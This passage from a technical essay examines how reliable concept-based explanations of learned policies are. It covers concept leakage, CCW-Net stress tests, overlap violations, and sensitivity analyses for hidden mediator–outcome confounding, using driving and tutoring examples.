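Suppose the "stopped vehicle" representation is 0.91 behind a stopped vehicle on a dry road and 0.97 behind one on a wet road, and concept accuracy is perfect. If half of all approaches have a stopped vehicle and half are wet, independently, the representation carries half a bit of information about the road, while the vehicle label carries none. If the policy brakes harder at 0.97 than at 0.91, the wet road is affecting braking through the vehicle representation. Zeroing the representation removes the influence of both the vehicle and the road, but the explanation attributes the whole effect to the vehicle.

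*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates leakage with a concept called "young" that encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model classify a person as male. The paper's leakage score starts with the concepts least correlated with the answer and compares how well the learned and true versions predict that answer. If the learned versions predict it better, they must contain extra information.

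A good leakage score doesn't show that the network uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each. One of them, ECBM, scored almost zero on both forms of leakage because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Leakage scores are also estimates, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of these estimates depends on the classifier used to compute them.

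*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, a hard bottleneck, which rounds each concept prediction to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head. This removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, but a slot that turns on only for cones will still turn on only for cones.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because real concept sets are almost never complete. A classifier whose concepts don't include scales will struggle to recognise reptiles unless information about scales reaches the output some other way. On this view, leakage is benign if the network stays accurate when a person corrects its concepts. Training can encourage this accuracy by penalising errors the network makes when every concept is set to its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that even a network without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if important concepts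 are missing.

This supports the network's accuracy more than its explanations. A policy that encodes roadworks as "stopped vehicle" might respond well to corrections, but when it brakes for roadworks, the dashboard will still show a stopped vehicle as the cause.

CCW-Net's design allows leakage because the concept labels don't constrain the direction of a slot. On aircraft control, Rountree and colleagues found an imitation error of 0.123 with 16 numbers per slot and 0.412 with one, so the network relies heavily on information beyond the presence of each concept. Some of this information, such as the steepness of a climb, arguably belongs to the concept, but the rest could be unrelated to it.

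### When the input fixes the label

One way to rule out the cones would be to compare cases with and without the concept among scenes with the same input. But the input normally fixes the label. A frame either shows a stopped vehicle or doesn't, so

$$P(C = 1 \mid X = x) = 0 \text{ or } 1$$

and positivity fails for every frame.

CCW-Net's training has this difficulty. Its necessity loss uses the slot value for the opposite label, which comes from a model that has learned how slot values depend on the label and the input. That model was never trained on an input with its label flipped, so it has to extrapolate.

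The training data can't determine whether the model relies on the label or the frame. One model might return about 0.9 when the label is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0. Another might ignore the label and return 0.9 when the frame shows a vehicle and 0.1 otherwise. Both fit the training data equally well, but for an empty road with the label flipped to 1, the first returns 0.9 and the second 0.1. With the second model, the substitution changes nothing, so the necessity loss would be close to zero however the head treats the slot.

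For positivity, Rountree and colleagues require the possible slot values for each input to include those around the observed one. This is not enough for the necessity loss, because the value for the opposite label is usually far from the observed one.

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study the same problem in text. They ask how much sooner a polite email gets a reply than a rude one. Topic and writing level may affect both tone and reply time, which is a reason to adjust for the whole text, but the text also determines the tone. They also warn that a model given both the tone and the text may not use the tone.

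Their solution is to adjust for less:

1. Train a model with two outputs, one predicting the reply time if the email is polite and the other if it is rude.
2. Replace each email with its two predictions. This discards wording that reveals the tone but has no other bearing on the reply.
3. Check whether the two predictions still give the tone away. If they do, the comparison remains impossible.
4. Otherwise, compare polite and rude emails that have similar predictions.

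The method assumes that the text contains every common cause of tone and reply time, that readers always perceive the tone the writer intended, and that polite and rude emails still overlap after step 2. A driving version would adjust for the roadworks but not for the pixels that depict the vehicle. If the vehicle is a roadworks lorry, those pixels may be impossible to separate from the roadworks.

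*Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) also discards part of the text, keeping a small set of words that is enough to account for confounding. Another option is to find or create the missing cases. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations* (2022) uses approximate counterfactuals, which are similar texts with a different concept value. People either write these texts or select them from existing data using metadata.

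### Matching similar inputs

To compare a climb with a dive, CCW-Net's evaluation takes slot values from real climbs and real dives that resemble a given test input, instead of using a model to supply them. Whether the comparison is valid then depends on how closely those examples resemble the input.

The method first rescales each of the K input features to have variance 1, then measures the distance between inputs i and i′ as

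$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(z_{ik} - z_{i'k})^2}$$

It samples only from inputs within a radius of 1.5, drawing each with probability proportional to exp(−d²/2τ²), where τ = 0.25. If no input lies within the radius, it uses the nearest one.

A radius of 1.5 excludes very little, because the difference between two independent values with variance 1 has variance 2, so two inputs picked at random are typically about √2, or 1.41, apart. The influence of distant inputs is limited mostly by the weights, which are 0.61 at a distance of 0.25, 0.14 at 0.5, 0.0003 at 1, and about one ten-millionth at 1.41.

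But the weights only rank the available inputs. If the nearest dive to some climb is 1.2 away and every other dive is 1.4 away, the method draws the nearest one about 64 times as often as any other, even though it is a poor match. The 96 draws for each comparison may then be mostly the same input. Reporting the distances of the matches drawn would show how often the matches are poor.

Close matches also have a drawback. The method presumably matches on the features that make something a climb, among others, so the climbs that most resemble dives are the shallow ones. Tight matching therefore compares borderline cases, while loose matching compares cases that also differ in other ways, such as speed or the position of the other aircraft. If those differences affect a slot, the method includes their effect on the output in that slot's share.

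### A placebo, wrong labels and missing concepts

Rountree and colleagues ran several stress tests on CCW-Net, using 16 numbers per slot and a wider encoder than the one used for their main results. This setup raised the normal active share on aircraft control to 97.3%.

| Change | Aircraft: active share | Aircraft: imitation error | CarRacing: active share | CarRacing: imitation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
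| None | 97.3% | 0.123 | 75.3% | 0.0025 |
| Placebo concept added | 61.1% | 0.123 | 51.3% | 0.0055 |
| 10% label noise | 71.6% | 0.121 | 61.8% | 0.0024 |
| 20% label noise | 66.1% | 0.121 | 44.9% | 0.0023 |
| Only 10% of data labelled | 93.3% | 0.125 | 77.9% | 0.0026 |
| One concept removed | 79.9–94.6% | 0.123–0.124 | 65.8–82.1% | 0.0036–0.0085 |
| Two concepts merged | 95.6–97.4% | 0.121–0.122 | 56.9–95.7% | 0.0015–0.0023 |

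The last three CarRacing results come from training with smaller batches, so the comparison with the first row is only approximate.

A placebo concept should have no influence on the output, but its slot accounted for 36.2% of the measured effect in aircraft control and 34.6% in CarRacing. When aircraft control used the smaller encoder, the slot accounted for 28.2% with the causal losses and 98.2% without them. The losses added only 6.4 points to the active share in the main test, so they seem to matter far more when the network has a spare slot.

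Rountree and colleagues don't say how they labelled the placebo, but they seem to have scored it as absent. On aircraft control, absent concepts had 38.9% of the effect, and subtracting the placebo's 36.2% leaves 2.7%, the same share as without a placebo. If the placebo's training labels were random, the encoder would do best by keeping its slot at a medium length in every scene. The head would then always have a slot whose direction could carry any information. If the labels were always "absent", training would push the slot's length towards zero, though the head could still amplify a faint signal.

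The measure records how much the head's output changes when a slot's value changes, so a slot that did nothing would score zero, apart from sampling noise, and could not have produced these figures. But the measure can exaggerate a slot's importance. In the earlier aircraft example, the calculation left out the main change of 1.00, and the remaining changes added up to only 0.10. A placebo that changed the pitch command by 0.05 would raise that total to 0.15 and account for a third of it, while having very little effect on the flying.

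This explanation doesn't apply to CarRacing, where the calculation assigns the main change to the active concept. The placebo's figure is 34.6% and the active concept's is 51.3%, so the placebo moved the output roughly two-thirds as far as the two slots whose labels had changed, which is strong evidence of leakage. For aircraft control, the evidence shows that something leaked into the placebo, but not how much the policy depended on it. Fixing the placebo slot at its average value and measuring the rise in imitation error would help determine how much.

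Adding 10% noise to the concept labels cut the active share on aircraft control from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy for the pursuit pair fell only from 96.4% to 96.2%. In CarRacing, accuracy fell by about one point and the active share fell by 13.5 points.

This may be because slots encode a concept's presence as length. If one label in ten is wrong, the best prediction for an absent concept is a length of about 0.1, not 0. An observer still reads 0.1 as "absent", so accuracy hardly changes, but the slot's length stays above 0 and the head can use what the slot contains. On aircraft control, imitation error fell slightly with noisy labels, as expected if the network had gained some capacity.

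Labelling only 10% of the aircraft data left the active share at 93.3%, far above the result of labelling all of it with 10% noise. A developer with a limited budget should therefore probably buy fewer labels and check them carefully.

Label errors cause a different problem when the analyst uses the labels to estimate an effect instead of to train a network. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) proves for text that, if the analyst adjusts for confounding in the text, such errors shrink the estimated effect towards zero but can't reverse its sign. Without the adjustment, the estimate can have the wrong sign.

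**Missing concepts.** Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, point out that existing methods for estimating concept effects assume that the data record every concept involved. Rountree and colleagues tested CCW-Net with a concept missing and concluded that it performs worse but does not fail outright.

Removing a concept was a mild test on aircraft control because exactly one of "climb" and "dive" always applies, so without a "climb" label, the absence of "dive" still indicates a climb. In CarRacing, no remaining concept is active in situations where the removed concept would have applied, so the averages leave those situations out. If "straight" is removed, for instance, the score covers only the bends, although an explanation would be most likely to go wrong on the straights.

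Merging "climb" and "dive" into one concept is more revealing. The merged concept is always present, so its label carries no information. The slots' lengths then identified the right one of the two only 55.6% of the time, no better than always guessing the more common one. Yet the imitation error was 0.122, no worse than before. A policy that issues pitch commands presumably needs to know whether it is climbing or diving, so this information must have reached the head through the direction of some slot. The active share was 97.4% because it measures whether the effect passes through slots for concepts that are present, not whether the information in those slots matches their names.

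### Cleaning the concept labels

Bahadori and Heckerman try to remove confounding from the labels before the network learns from them. They assume that each annotation c is the sum of a part that depends on the correct answer y, a part that depends on a hidden confounder u, and noise. In their case, y is the species of bird and u might be the lighting. If u is independent of y, averaging over all the photographs of a species turns the unwanted parts into a constant:

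$$c = f(y) + h(u) + \text{noise} \quad\Rightarrow\quad E[c \mid y] = f(y) + \text{constant}$$

The species acts as the instrument because it is related to the concept and is assumed to be unrelated to the confounder. The encoder then learns to predict the species average from the photograph, and a classifier learns to predict the species from the encoder's output.

In one photograph of a pelagic cormorant, an annotator marked the back as definitely green, apparently because of the image's colour and reflections. That annotation counts as 1.0, but the average for the species was 0.12, and the debiased network predicted 0.11. Across all test photographs, the correct species was among the network's top five guesses 49.3% of the time, up from 39.5%.

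The method corrects annotators' mistakes, but it would not fix the problem in the spatulate-bill example. There the background depends on the species, so u and y are not independent. After averaging, the target is still near 1 for species with spatulate bills and near 0 for starlings. The species with spatulate bills still appear on water, so the encoder can still use the water to predict the target.

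It would suit a driving policy even less. The correct answer y would be the expert's action, so every moment of hard braking would get the same target for "stopped vehicle", perhaps 0.7, whether or not the frame showed one. The representation would then partly stand for "the expert is braking", so using it to explain why the car braked would be nearly circular. Roadworks also make experts brake, which again violates the independence assumption.

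### Causal links among concepts

A standard concept bottleneck connects every concept directly to the output. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) object in *Causal Concept Graph Models* that concepts influence one another. If a network estimates insurance premiums from smoking and other health conditions, setting "smoking" to false should also change its estimate of the person's health.

Their network learns which concepts to predict from which others. It starts from how well each label predicts the others, drops weak links, and penalises loops, so that the remaining links form chains of cause and effect. During training, it predicts concepts from the true labels of linked concepts instead of their predicted values, which reduces leakage. An engineer could switch off "hazard lights" and see "stopped vehicle" change, and then the braking. If the network predicted the concepts in parallel,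 she would see only the direct effect of the "hazard lights" slot on the brakes.

Dominici and colleagues state explicitly that these links describe the network's reasoning, not the world. A model might predict heart attacks well by inferring smoking from lung cancer, although smoking causes the cancer. Similarly, if roadworks make both cones and stopped vehicles more common, the network may learn a link from cones to stopped vehicles. That link would accurately describe the network but mislead anyone who read it as a fact about traffic.

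Each concept also receives its own unnamed information, computed from the input, so information about the road surface could still reach the brakes through "stopped vehicle", whatever the links are.

In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) aim for links between concepts that match real causal relationships. They argue that concept-based models fail to account for the true causal mechanisms behind the data, which limits how well they cope with new conditions. Their approach needs a correct causal diagram of the concepts, and the diagram's accuracy depends on the knowledge or data used to build it. Even a correct diagram doesn't guarantee that the representation labelled "stopped vehicle" responds to stopped vehicles.

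### Different explanations that pass the same interventions

In CCW-Net, the designers assign each slot to a concept before training. In an ordinary network, the analyst has to find the representation herself, and she may find several that support incompatible explanations.

Suppose a layer stores the distance to the vehicle ahead, d, and the closing speed, v, and the policy brakes in proportion to v/d. One analyst claims the layer holds distance and speed, and later layers do the division. She replaces d with its value from another scene, and the braking changes as she predicted. A second analyst claims the layer already holds the time to collision, t = d/v. He replaces t while keeping v the same by setting d to the new t multiplied by v, and the braking changes as he predicted too. No intervention of either kind can show which analyst is right about what the network has computed by that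 layer.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of ambiguity by listing every candidate explanation for very small networks. Several algorithms could fit the same network, and the same algorithm could fit different parts of it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved under fairly general assumptions that an analyst can match any network to any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. The paper also reported a perfect match for language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

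Allowing only simple mappings, such as weighted sums of activations, relies on an assumption about how networks store information, which needs its own evidence. This restriction would rule out the second analyst's explanation if the layer stored distance and speed directly, because d/v is not a weighted sum of d and v. But if the layer stored their logarithms, the logarithm of t would be a weighted sum, and his explanation would be allowed again.

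Méloux and colleagues suggest, more pragmatically, that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for a developer who only wants to adjust the braking, since both analysts would get the adjustment right. It is less helpful to an accident investigator who has to say what the car was responding to, because the slot that read 0.60 for cones alone would pass every overwriting test whether it was named "stopped vehicle" or "roadworks".

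## Measuring how much hidden confounding would overturn an explanation

An accident investigator who has only a log can't overwrite a slot or send another van down the road. Her explanation depends on the no-confounding conditions, and no amount of logged data can prove them. She can still find out how easily it would fail, in four steps:

1. List the factors that might affect two of the three variables: the vehicle's nearness A, the representation M and the braking Y.
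2. Look for traces of these factors with negative controls, which are comparisons whose true effect must be zero.
3. Calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion.
4. Report the answer with the assumptions behind it.

### Lists and negative controls

For each factor on the list, she should note which variables it affects, in which direction, and whether the vehicle's nearness can affect it. The direction determines whether the concept's influence looks too large or too small. She should check the effect of nearness because several of the methods below allow only for factors that the treatment doesn't affect. Cones usually meet this condition, but a van's hazard lights don't, because the camera picks them up only from close by.

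A negative control needs an outcome that the representation can't influence but the suspected factor can. Suppose a human driver passed the same van a minute earlier, and somebody recorded how hard she braked. In the earlier linear example, where the van's distance is random and cones raise both M and the braking, let her braking be 0.3A + U + noise. The policy's representation can't have affected her, so M's true effect on her braking is zero. But regressing her braking on A and M gives M a coefficient of 0.5, so something in the scene must be linking M to her braking.

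The investigator could correct for the confounding by subtracting the 0.5 from 0.9, the coefficient her regression for the policy gave M, which leaves the correct 0.4. But this works only because the driver and the policy respond equally strongly to cones, which she would have to assume.

The control can also replace the cause with a variable that can't affect the braking. For example, a second network with no connection to the brakes might compute its own "stopped vehicle" value from the same scene. If that value still predicts the braking among approaches with the same A and M, the log is missing something that affects both. The placebo concept in CCW-Net was a similar check on the network itself.

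A negative control that shows no association is weaker evidence than one that does, because it can detect only hidden factors that affect the control. Human drivers may ignore cones that the policy brakes for, and then the drivers' braking would show no trace of the cones.

### A sensitivity analysis for the linear model

Imai and colleagues measure hidden mediator–outcome confounding with a single correlation. They start from three linear equations, here without the constants:

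$$
\begin{aligned}
M &= b_2A + e_2 \\
Y &= b_3A + gM + e_3 \\
Y &= b_1A + e_1
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two equations describe how the representation and the braking arise. Substituting the first into the second gives the third, so the third equation's error is e₁ = g e₂ + e₃. The indirect effect is b₂g. Because the treatment is random, ordinary regression estimates b₁ and b₂ correctly, but it does not estimate g correctly if a hidden factor affects both M and Y.

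The sensitivity parameter ρ is the correlation between e₂ and e₃. A factor that raises both M and the braking makes ρ positive. The investigator can't estimate ρ from the log, because regressing Y on A and M always produces residuals that are uncorrelated with M, whether or not the true errors are. She can estimate the standard deviations s₁ and s₂ of e₁ and e₂, and the correlation r between e₁ and e₂.

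If she supplies a value of ρ, these determine g. The part of e₁ that e₂ can't predict has variance s₁²(1 − r²). It must equal the part of e₃ that e₂ can't predict, because the rest of e₁ is just a multiple of e₂. If s₃ is the standard deviation of e₃, then

$$s_3 = s_1\sqrt{\frac{1-r^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

The covariance of e₁ and e₂ gives a second equation:

$$r\,s_1s_2 = g\,s_2^2 + \rho\,s_2s_3$$

Solving this for g, substituting s₃ and multiplying by b₂ gives the formula that Imai and colleagues prove:

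$$\mathrm{IE}(\rho) = \frac{b_2s_1}{s_2}\left[r - \rho\sqrt{\frac{1-r^2}{1-\rho^2}}\right]$$

At ρ = 0, this is the ordinary estimate. It reaches zero when ρ = r, and the investigator can calculate r directly from her data.

In the example where cones affect both M and Y, b₂ = 0.5, s₁ = 1.77, s₂ = 1.41 and r = 0.72. The total effect is 0.5 for every value of ρ, so the direct effect is 0.5 minus the indirect effect.

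| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Concept's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 63% |
| 0.5 (the truth) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 40% |
| 0.72 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.9 | −0.44 | 0.94 | Not meaningful |

The concept carries some of the effect for any ρ below 0.72, but it carries most of the effect only for ρ below about 0.42. A sensitivity analysis that reports only the ρ at which the effect reaches zero can therefore make a claim about the concept's share look much safer than it is.

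### Judging whether the correlation is plausible

Few people have a feel for correlations between error terms. Imai and colleagues translate ρ into the share of the remaining variance that a hidden factor explains, where "remaining" means what the variables in each equation leave unexplained:

$$\rho^2 = R^2_M \times R^2_Y$$

In the example, cones account for half of the remaining variance in M and half of that in Y, so ρ is 0.5. To remove the indirect effect entirely, a factor would have to explain 72% of each, or some other pair of shares with the same product. A factor that explained less than 52% of either one couldn't remove the effect entirely, even if it explained all of the other.

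The investigator can use a recorded factor to judge how much a hidden one might matter. Suppose rain explains 5% of the remaining variance in M and 8% in the braking. A hidden factor as strong as rain would have a ρ of about 0.06 and lower the estimate only from 0.45 to 0.42. Cones are much stronger than rain in this example, so this small change would falsely reassure her. The comparison helps only if she has reason to think she recorded the strongest factors, perhaps from what engineers know about the detector's usual mistakes.

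Imai and colleagues found that the indirect effect in the study of news reports about a Klan rally keeps its sign unless ρ is below −0.68. When sampling error is taken into account, the confidence interval includes zero for any ρ between −0.79 and −0.49. They add that the sign holds if the hidden factor explains less than 27.7% of the remaining variance in either variable. But by their own formula, the limit should be 0.68², or 46%. The study's published averages and standard deviations are consistent with −0.68, so 27.7% is probably the mistake.

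This robustness depends heavily on the equations being linear. Imai and colleagues repeated the analysis without that assumption, after reducing the mediator and the outcome to high or low. They sorted people into types by how each person would respond to each combination of news report and attitude. Their new parameter was the largest difference, across types, between a type's share among people with a high mediator value and its share among people with a low one. A difference of about two percentage points was enough to make the data consistent with an effect of zero. They caution that the two analyses are hard to compare directly, but conclude that much of the apparent certainty could come from the assumption of linearity rather than the data.

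### A tutoring policy and the students' engagement

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this analysis to a learned policy that chooses practice problems for students on a Python course, based on their code and their conversations with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned students at ten Taipei high schools to this policy or to a fixed easy-to-hard sequence. Both groups had the same lessons and chatbot. After about five months, they took a written exam without digital devices.

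Of the 1,047 students who enrolled, 770 were in the main analysis, and the share excluded was almost the same in both groups. The policy raised exam scores by about 0.15 standard deviations. The excluded students included 154 in their final year, for whom the policy started late. Adding them back lowers the estimate to about 0.11, and it is no longer significant at the 5% level.

The proposed explanation is that the policy helped by keeping students engaged, measured by their total time on the platform. This is a world-level claim with a mediator in the students' behaviour. In a subset of 712 students with complete records, the results were:

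| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect, through time | 0.193 | 0.137 to 0.252 |
| Direct effect | −0.031 | −0.170 to 0.109 |
| Total effect | 0.162 | 0.034 to 0.298 |

The paper's main text gives an indirect effect of 0.185. Using the number of attempts instead of time gave 0.153. Chung and colleagues conclude that engagement accounts for almost all of the benefit, though they say the estimates are not necessarily causal. The interval for the share that passes through time runs from 57% to 511%.

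The indirect effect reaches zero at a ρ of about 0.3. A hidden factor could produce that ρ by explaining 30% of the remaining variance in both time and scores, or 60% in time and 15% in scores. A factor at the 30% level would explain about 22% of the total variance in scores, nearly as much as the 25% explained by everything in the main regression, including school, background and prior skill. Diligence might explain that much, since diligent students probably spend longer on the platform and also revise more for the exam. The survey asked students why they took the course, which captures diligence only partly.

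Even a weaker factor that explained 15% of the remaining variance in each would reduce the indirect effect to about 0.10, so engagement would account for roughly 60% of the benefit instead of nearly all of it.

The calculation also leaves out any confounder that the policy itself affects, and the study has two possible ones. Students in the policy group had conversations with the chatbot that a language model rated as better, and they received harder problems on average. Either difference could both lengthen time on the platform and improve learning in some other way. Chung and colleagues assigned difficulty at random in a pilot and found no significant effect on scores, but that analysis had only 28 students, far too few to rule one out. Since the platform recorded both conversation quality and difficulty, the researchers could estimate an interventional effect that allows for them, though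 diligence would remain a problem.

Randomisation supports the claim that the policy raised scores. Attributing the gain to engagement requires the further assumption that, among students in the same group with the same recorded background, those who spent more time would not have done better anyway.

### Bounds without a linear model

For binary outcomes such as hard braking, *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2016) replaces the linear equations with two ratios. It measures effects as risk ratios, so the total effect is the product of the direct and indirect effects.

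The first ratio, R₁, is the most that the hidden factor can multiply the chance of hard braking when the vehicle is near and M is fixed. The second, R₂, concerns approaches with the same M. It is the most that any state of the hidden factor, such as "no cones", can be more common with a near vehicle than with a far one. As in the linear example, cones can be unrelated to the vehicle's distance overall but related to it among approaches with the same M. The two ratios combine into a bounding factor:

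$$\mathrm{BF} = \frac{R_1R_2}{R_1+R_2-1}$$

The true direct effect is at least its estimate divided by BF, and the true indirect effect is at most its estimate multiplied by BF.

These bounds guard against overestimating the direct effect, but the usual worry is overestimating a concept's indirect effect. Swapping near and far in the definition of R₂ reverses the argument, so the true indirect effect is then at least the estimate divided by BF.

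Suppose the direct effect estimated from the log is 1.5 and the indirect effect is 1.6, so a near vehicle makes hard braking 2.4 times as likely. If the investigator is confident that neither ratio exceeds 2, BF is at most 4/3. The indirect effect is then at least 1.2 and the direct effect at most 2.0, so the concept matters, but perhaps much less than the estimate suggests.

She can also work backwards without choosing the ratios. To explain away an estimated risk ratio E completely, both ratios must exceed E, and the larger must exceed

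$$E + \sqrt{E(E-1)}$$

For a risk ratio of 1.6, this threshold, called the E-value, is 2.58. Smith and VanderWeele (2019) apply E-values to mediation. A high E-value means that only a strong confounder could overturn the explanation, but judging whether one exists requires knowledge of the roads and detectors.

Ding and VanderWeele give the example of a genetic variant that may raise the risk of lung cancer both through smoking and by other routes. The estimated direct effect was 1.72, with an interval from 1.34 to 2.21. Hidden confounding could explain away this estimate only if both ratios exceeded 1.72 and one exceeded 2.83. It could bring the lower end of the interval down to 1 only if both ratios exceeded 1.34 and one exceeded 2.02.

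R₂ is hard to judge because it describes a relation that selection on M creates. Ding and VanderWeele cite a rule of thumb that R₂ is usually smaller than both the ratio linking treatment to mediator and the ratio linking hidden factor to mediator. The first ratio keeps R₂ small when the treatment barely affects the mediator, but a good "stopped vehicle" representation responds strongly to vehicles, so here that ratio is large and doesn't limit R₂ much. The investigator then has to argue that the second ratio is small because cones have little effect on the detector.

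The method also assumes that the hidden factor is unrelated to the treatment under the same recorded conditions. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) instead covers a hidden factor that affects both treatment and outcome, but assumes that no other confounding remains. *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026) covers confounding between the mediator and the outcome, and lets its strength vary with the mediator's value. That would suit a detector that is confused by cones mainly when its reading is mid-range.

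### Using two proxies for the hidden factor

Sometimes the log contains imperfect measurements of the hidden factor. Suppose nobody counted the cones on each approach, but the investigator has the number W of roadworks permits for the street and a cone count Z from a car that passed the day before. W and Z each equal the true number of cones plus an independent error of variance 1.

Adding both to the regression as ordinary controls lowers the estimated indirect effect only from 0.45 to 0.325, because they are noisy. Proximal methods use one proxy to correct for the errors in the other. In the linear case, this takes two regressions:

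1. Regress W on A, M and Z, and keep the predicted value of W.
2. Regress Y on A, M and that prediction.

The error in W is unrelated to A, M and Z, so the prediction of W is also the best prediction of the number of cones from those three variables. The second regression then gives the correct coefficients, 0.3 for A and 0.4 for M, and an indirect effect of 0.20.

Zhang and colleagues set out the general requirements for a hidden factor that the treatment affects, and credit earlier work with the version for factors that precede the treatment. Given the recorded variables, Z may influence the mediator but must be related to the outcome only through the hidden factor. W may influence the outcome but must be related to the mediator and to Z only through the hidden factor. Both must also be detailed enough to stand in for the hidden factor, which a yes-or-no record can't do if the factor has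 three levels.

These requirements replace one untestable assumption with others, which may be easier to defend. Street permits can't influence a camera. But the two proxies might share errors if, for example, short-term works need no permit and often start after the earlier car has passed. If half of each proxy's error variance comes from a shared source, the two-step method gives 0.325, the same wrong answer as the ordinary controls.

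### Concepts that nobody labelled

The hidden factor may be a concept that the network uses but nobody labelled. Gao and Chen try to compensate for such concepts. Their method, MCCE, takes the network's internal encoding of each input, removes everything the recorded concepts can predict, and treats what remains as "pseudo-concepts". A linear model then predicts the network's output from the recorded concepts and the pseudo-concepts together.

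The test of MCCE used the restaurant reviews in CEBaB and hid one or two of the four labelled aspects. With two hidden, MCCE's average error in the estimated effects for the language model BERT was 1.02, compared with 1.29 for a model that used only the recorded concepts. A rival method that learns from human-written counterfactuals had an error of 1.01. MCCE has the practical advantage of needing no counterfactuals.

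However, the improvement probably doesn't come from removing confounding. Suppose a stopped vehicle adds 0.5 to the braking, each unit of cones adds 1, and scenes with a stopped vehicle have 0.5 more units of cones on average. A regression on the vehicle label alone gives a coefficient of 1.0 instead of 0.5. MCCE's pseudo-concepts contain only the part of the cones that the vehicle label doesn't predict, so they are uncorrelated with the label, and adding them to a least-squares regression leaves the label's coefficient at 1.0. In Gao and Chen's published equations, the same is true for every recorded concept.

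MCCE estimates an effect by predicting the output for the changed concept and subtracting the network's actual output for the original text. The error in this difference is probably lower because the pseudo-concepts make the prediction fit each text better. That is useful for explaining individual cases, but an investigator shouldn't rely on it to correct a concept's coefficient for missing concepts.

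### The assumption each method makes instead

Two more methods replace ignorability with other assumptions. Cheng and colleagues reconstruct the hidden factor from proxies, and Yuan and Qu reconstruct it from several mediators. Each of these methods could fail for a driving policy in a different way.

| Method | Assumption in place of ignorability | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues | Linear equations, a treatment as good as random, and a ρ within the stated range | The brakes respond to M only above a threshold |
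| Ding and VanderWeele | A hidden factor unrelated to the treatment, and two ratios within stated limits | Roadworks also stop the traffic ahead |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two detailed proxies, linked only through the hidden factor and recorded variables | Both proxies miss the same roadworks |
| Cheng and colleagues | Proxies good enough to recover how the hidden factor varies with everything else | The log has no trace of the radar |
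| Yuan and Qu | Mediators independent of one another, given the treatment and the hidden factor | One layer feeds several concepts |
| Gao and Chen | An output linear in all the concepts, and an encoding that contains the missing ones | Missing concepts occur together with recorded ones |

The first two methods give a range of answers, and the others give a single estimate. A single estimate is more convenient, but it can hide how much it depends on the assumption. An investigator who uses proxies should therefore also show how her estimate changes if the proxies' errors are related.

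### What to disclose

The AGReMA statement (2021) is a general guideline for reporting mediation analyses. For a concept-based explanation, a reader needs at least the following:

- **The claim.** Say whether it concerns the network, the world or both, and which indirect effect the figure estimates.
- **The causal diagram.** Include the suspected confounders that nobody recorded, and mark any that the treatment could affect.
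- **The overlap.** Give the number of cases with a far vehicle and a high M, since the indirect effect depends on them.
- **The negative controls.** Report all of them, including those that found a problem.
- **The sensitivity analysis.** Give the strength of confounding that would change the stated conclusion, as well as the strength that would reduce the effect to zero, and compare both with a recorded factor.
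- **The form of the model.** Say whether the result survives without the assumption of linearity.

For the linear example, the central part of such a report could be short: "Bringing the vehicle one unit nearer increases braking by 0.5. If no hidden factor affects both the representation and the braking, 0.45 of that 0.5 passes through the stopped-vehicle concept. A hidden factor that explained half of the remaining variance in each would reduce the 0.45 to 0.20. Roadworks could be such a factor, and nobody recorded them."
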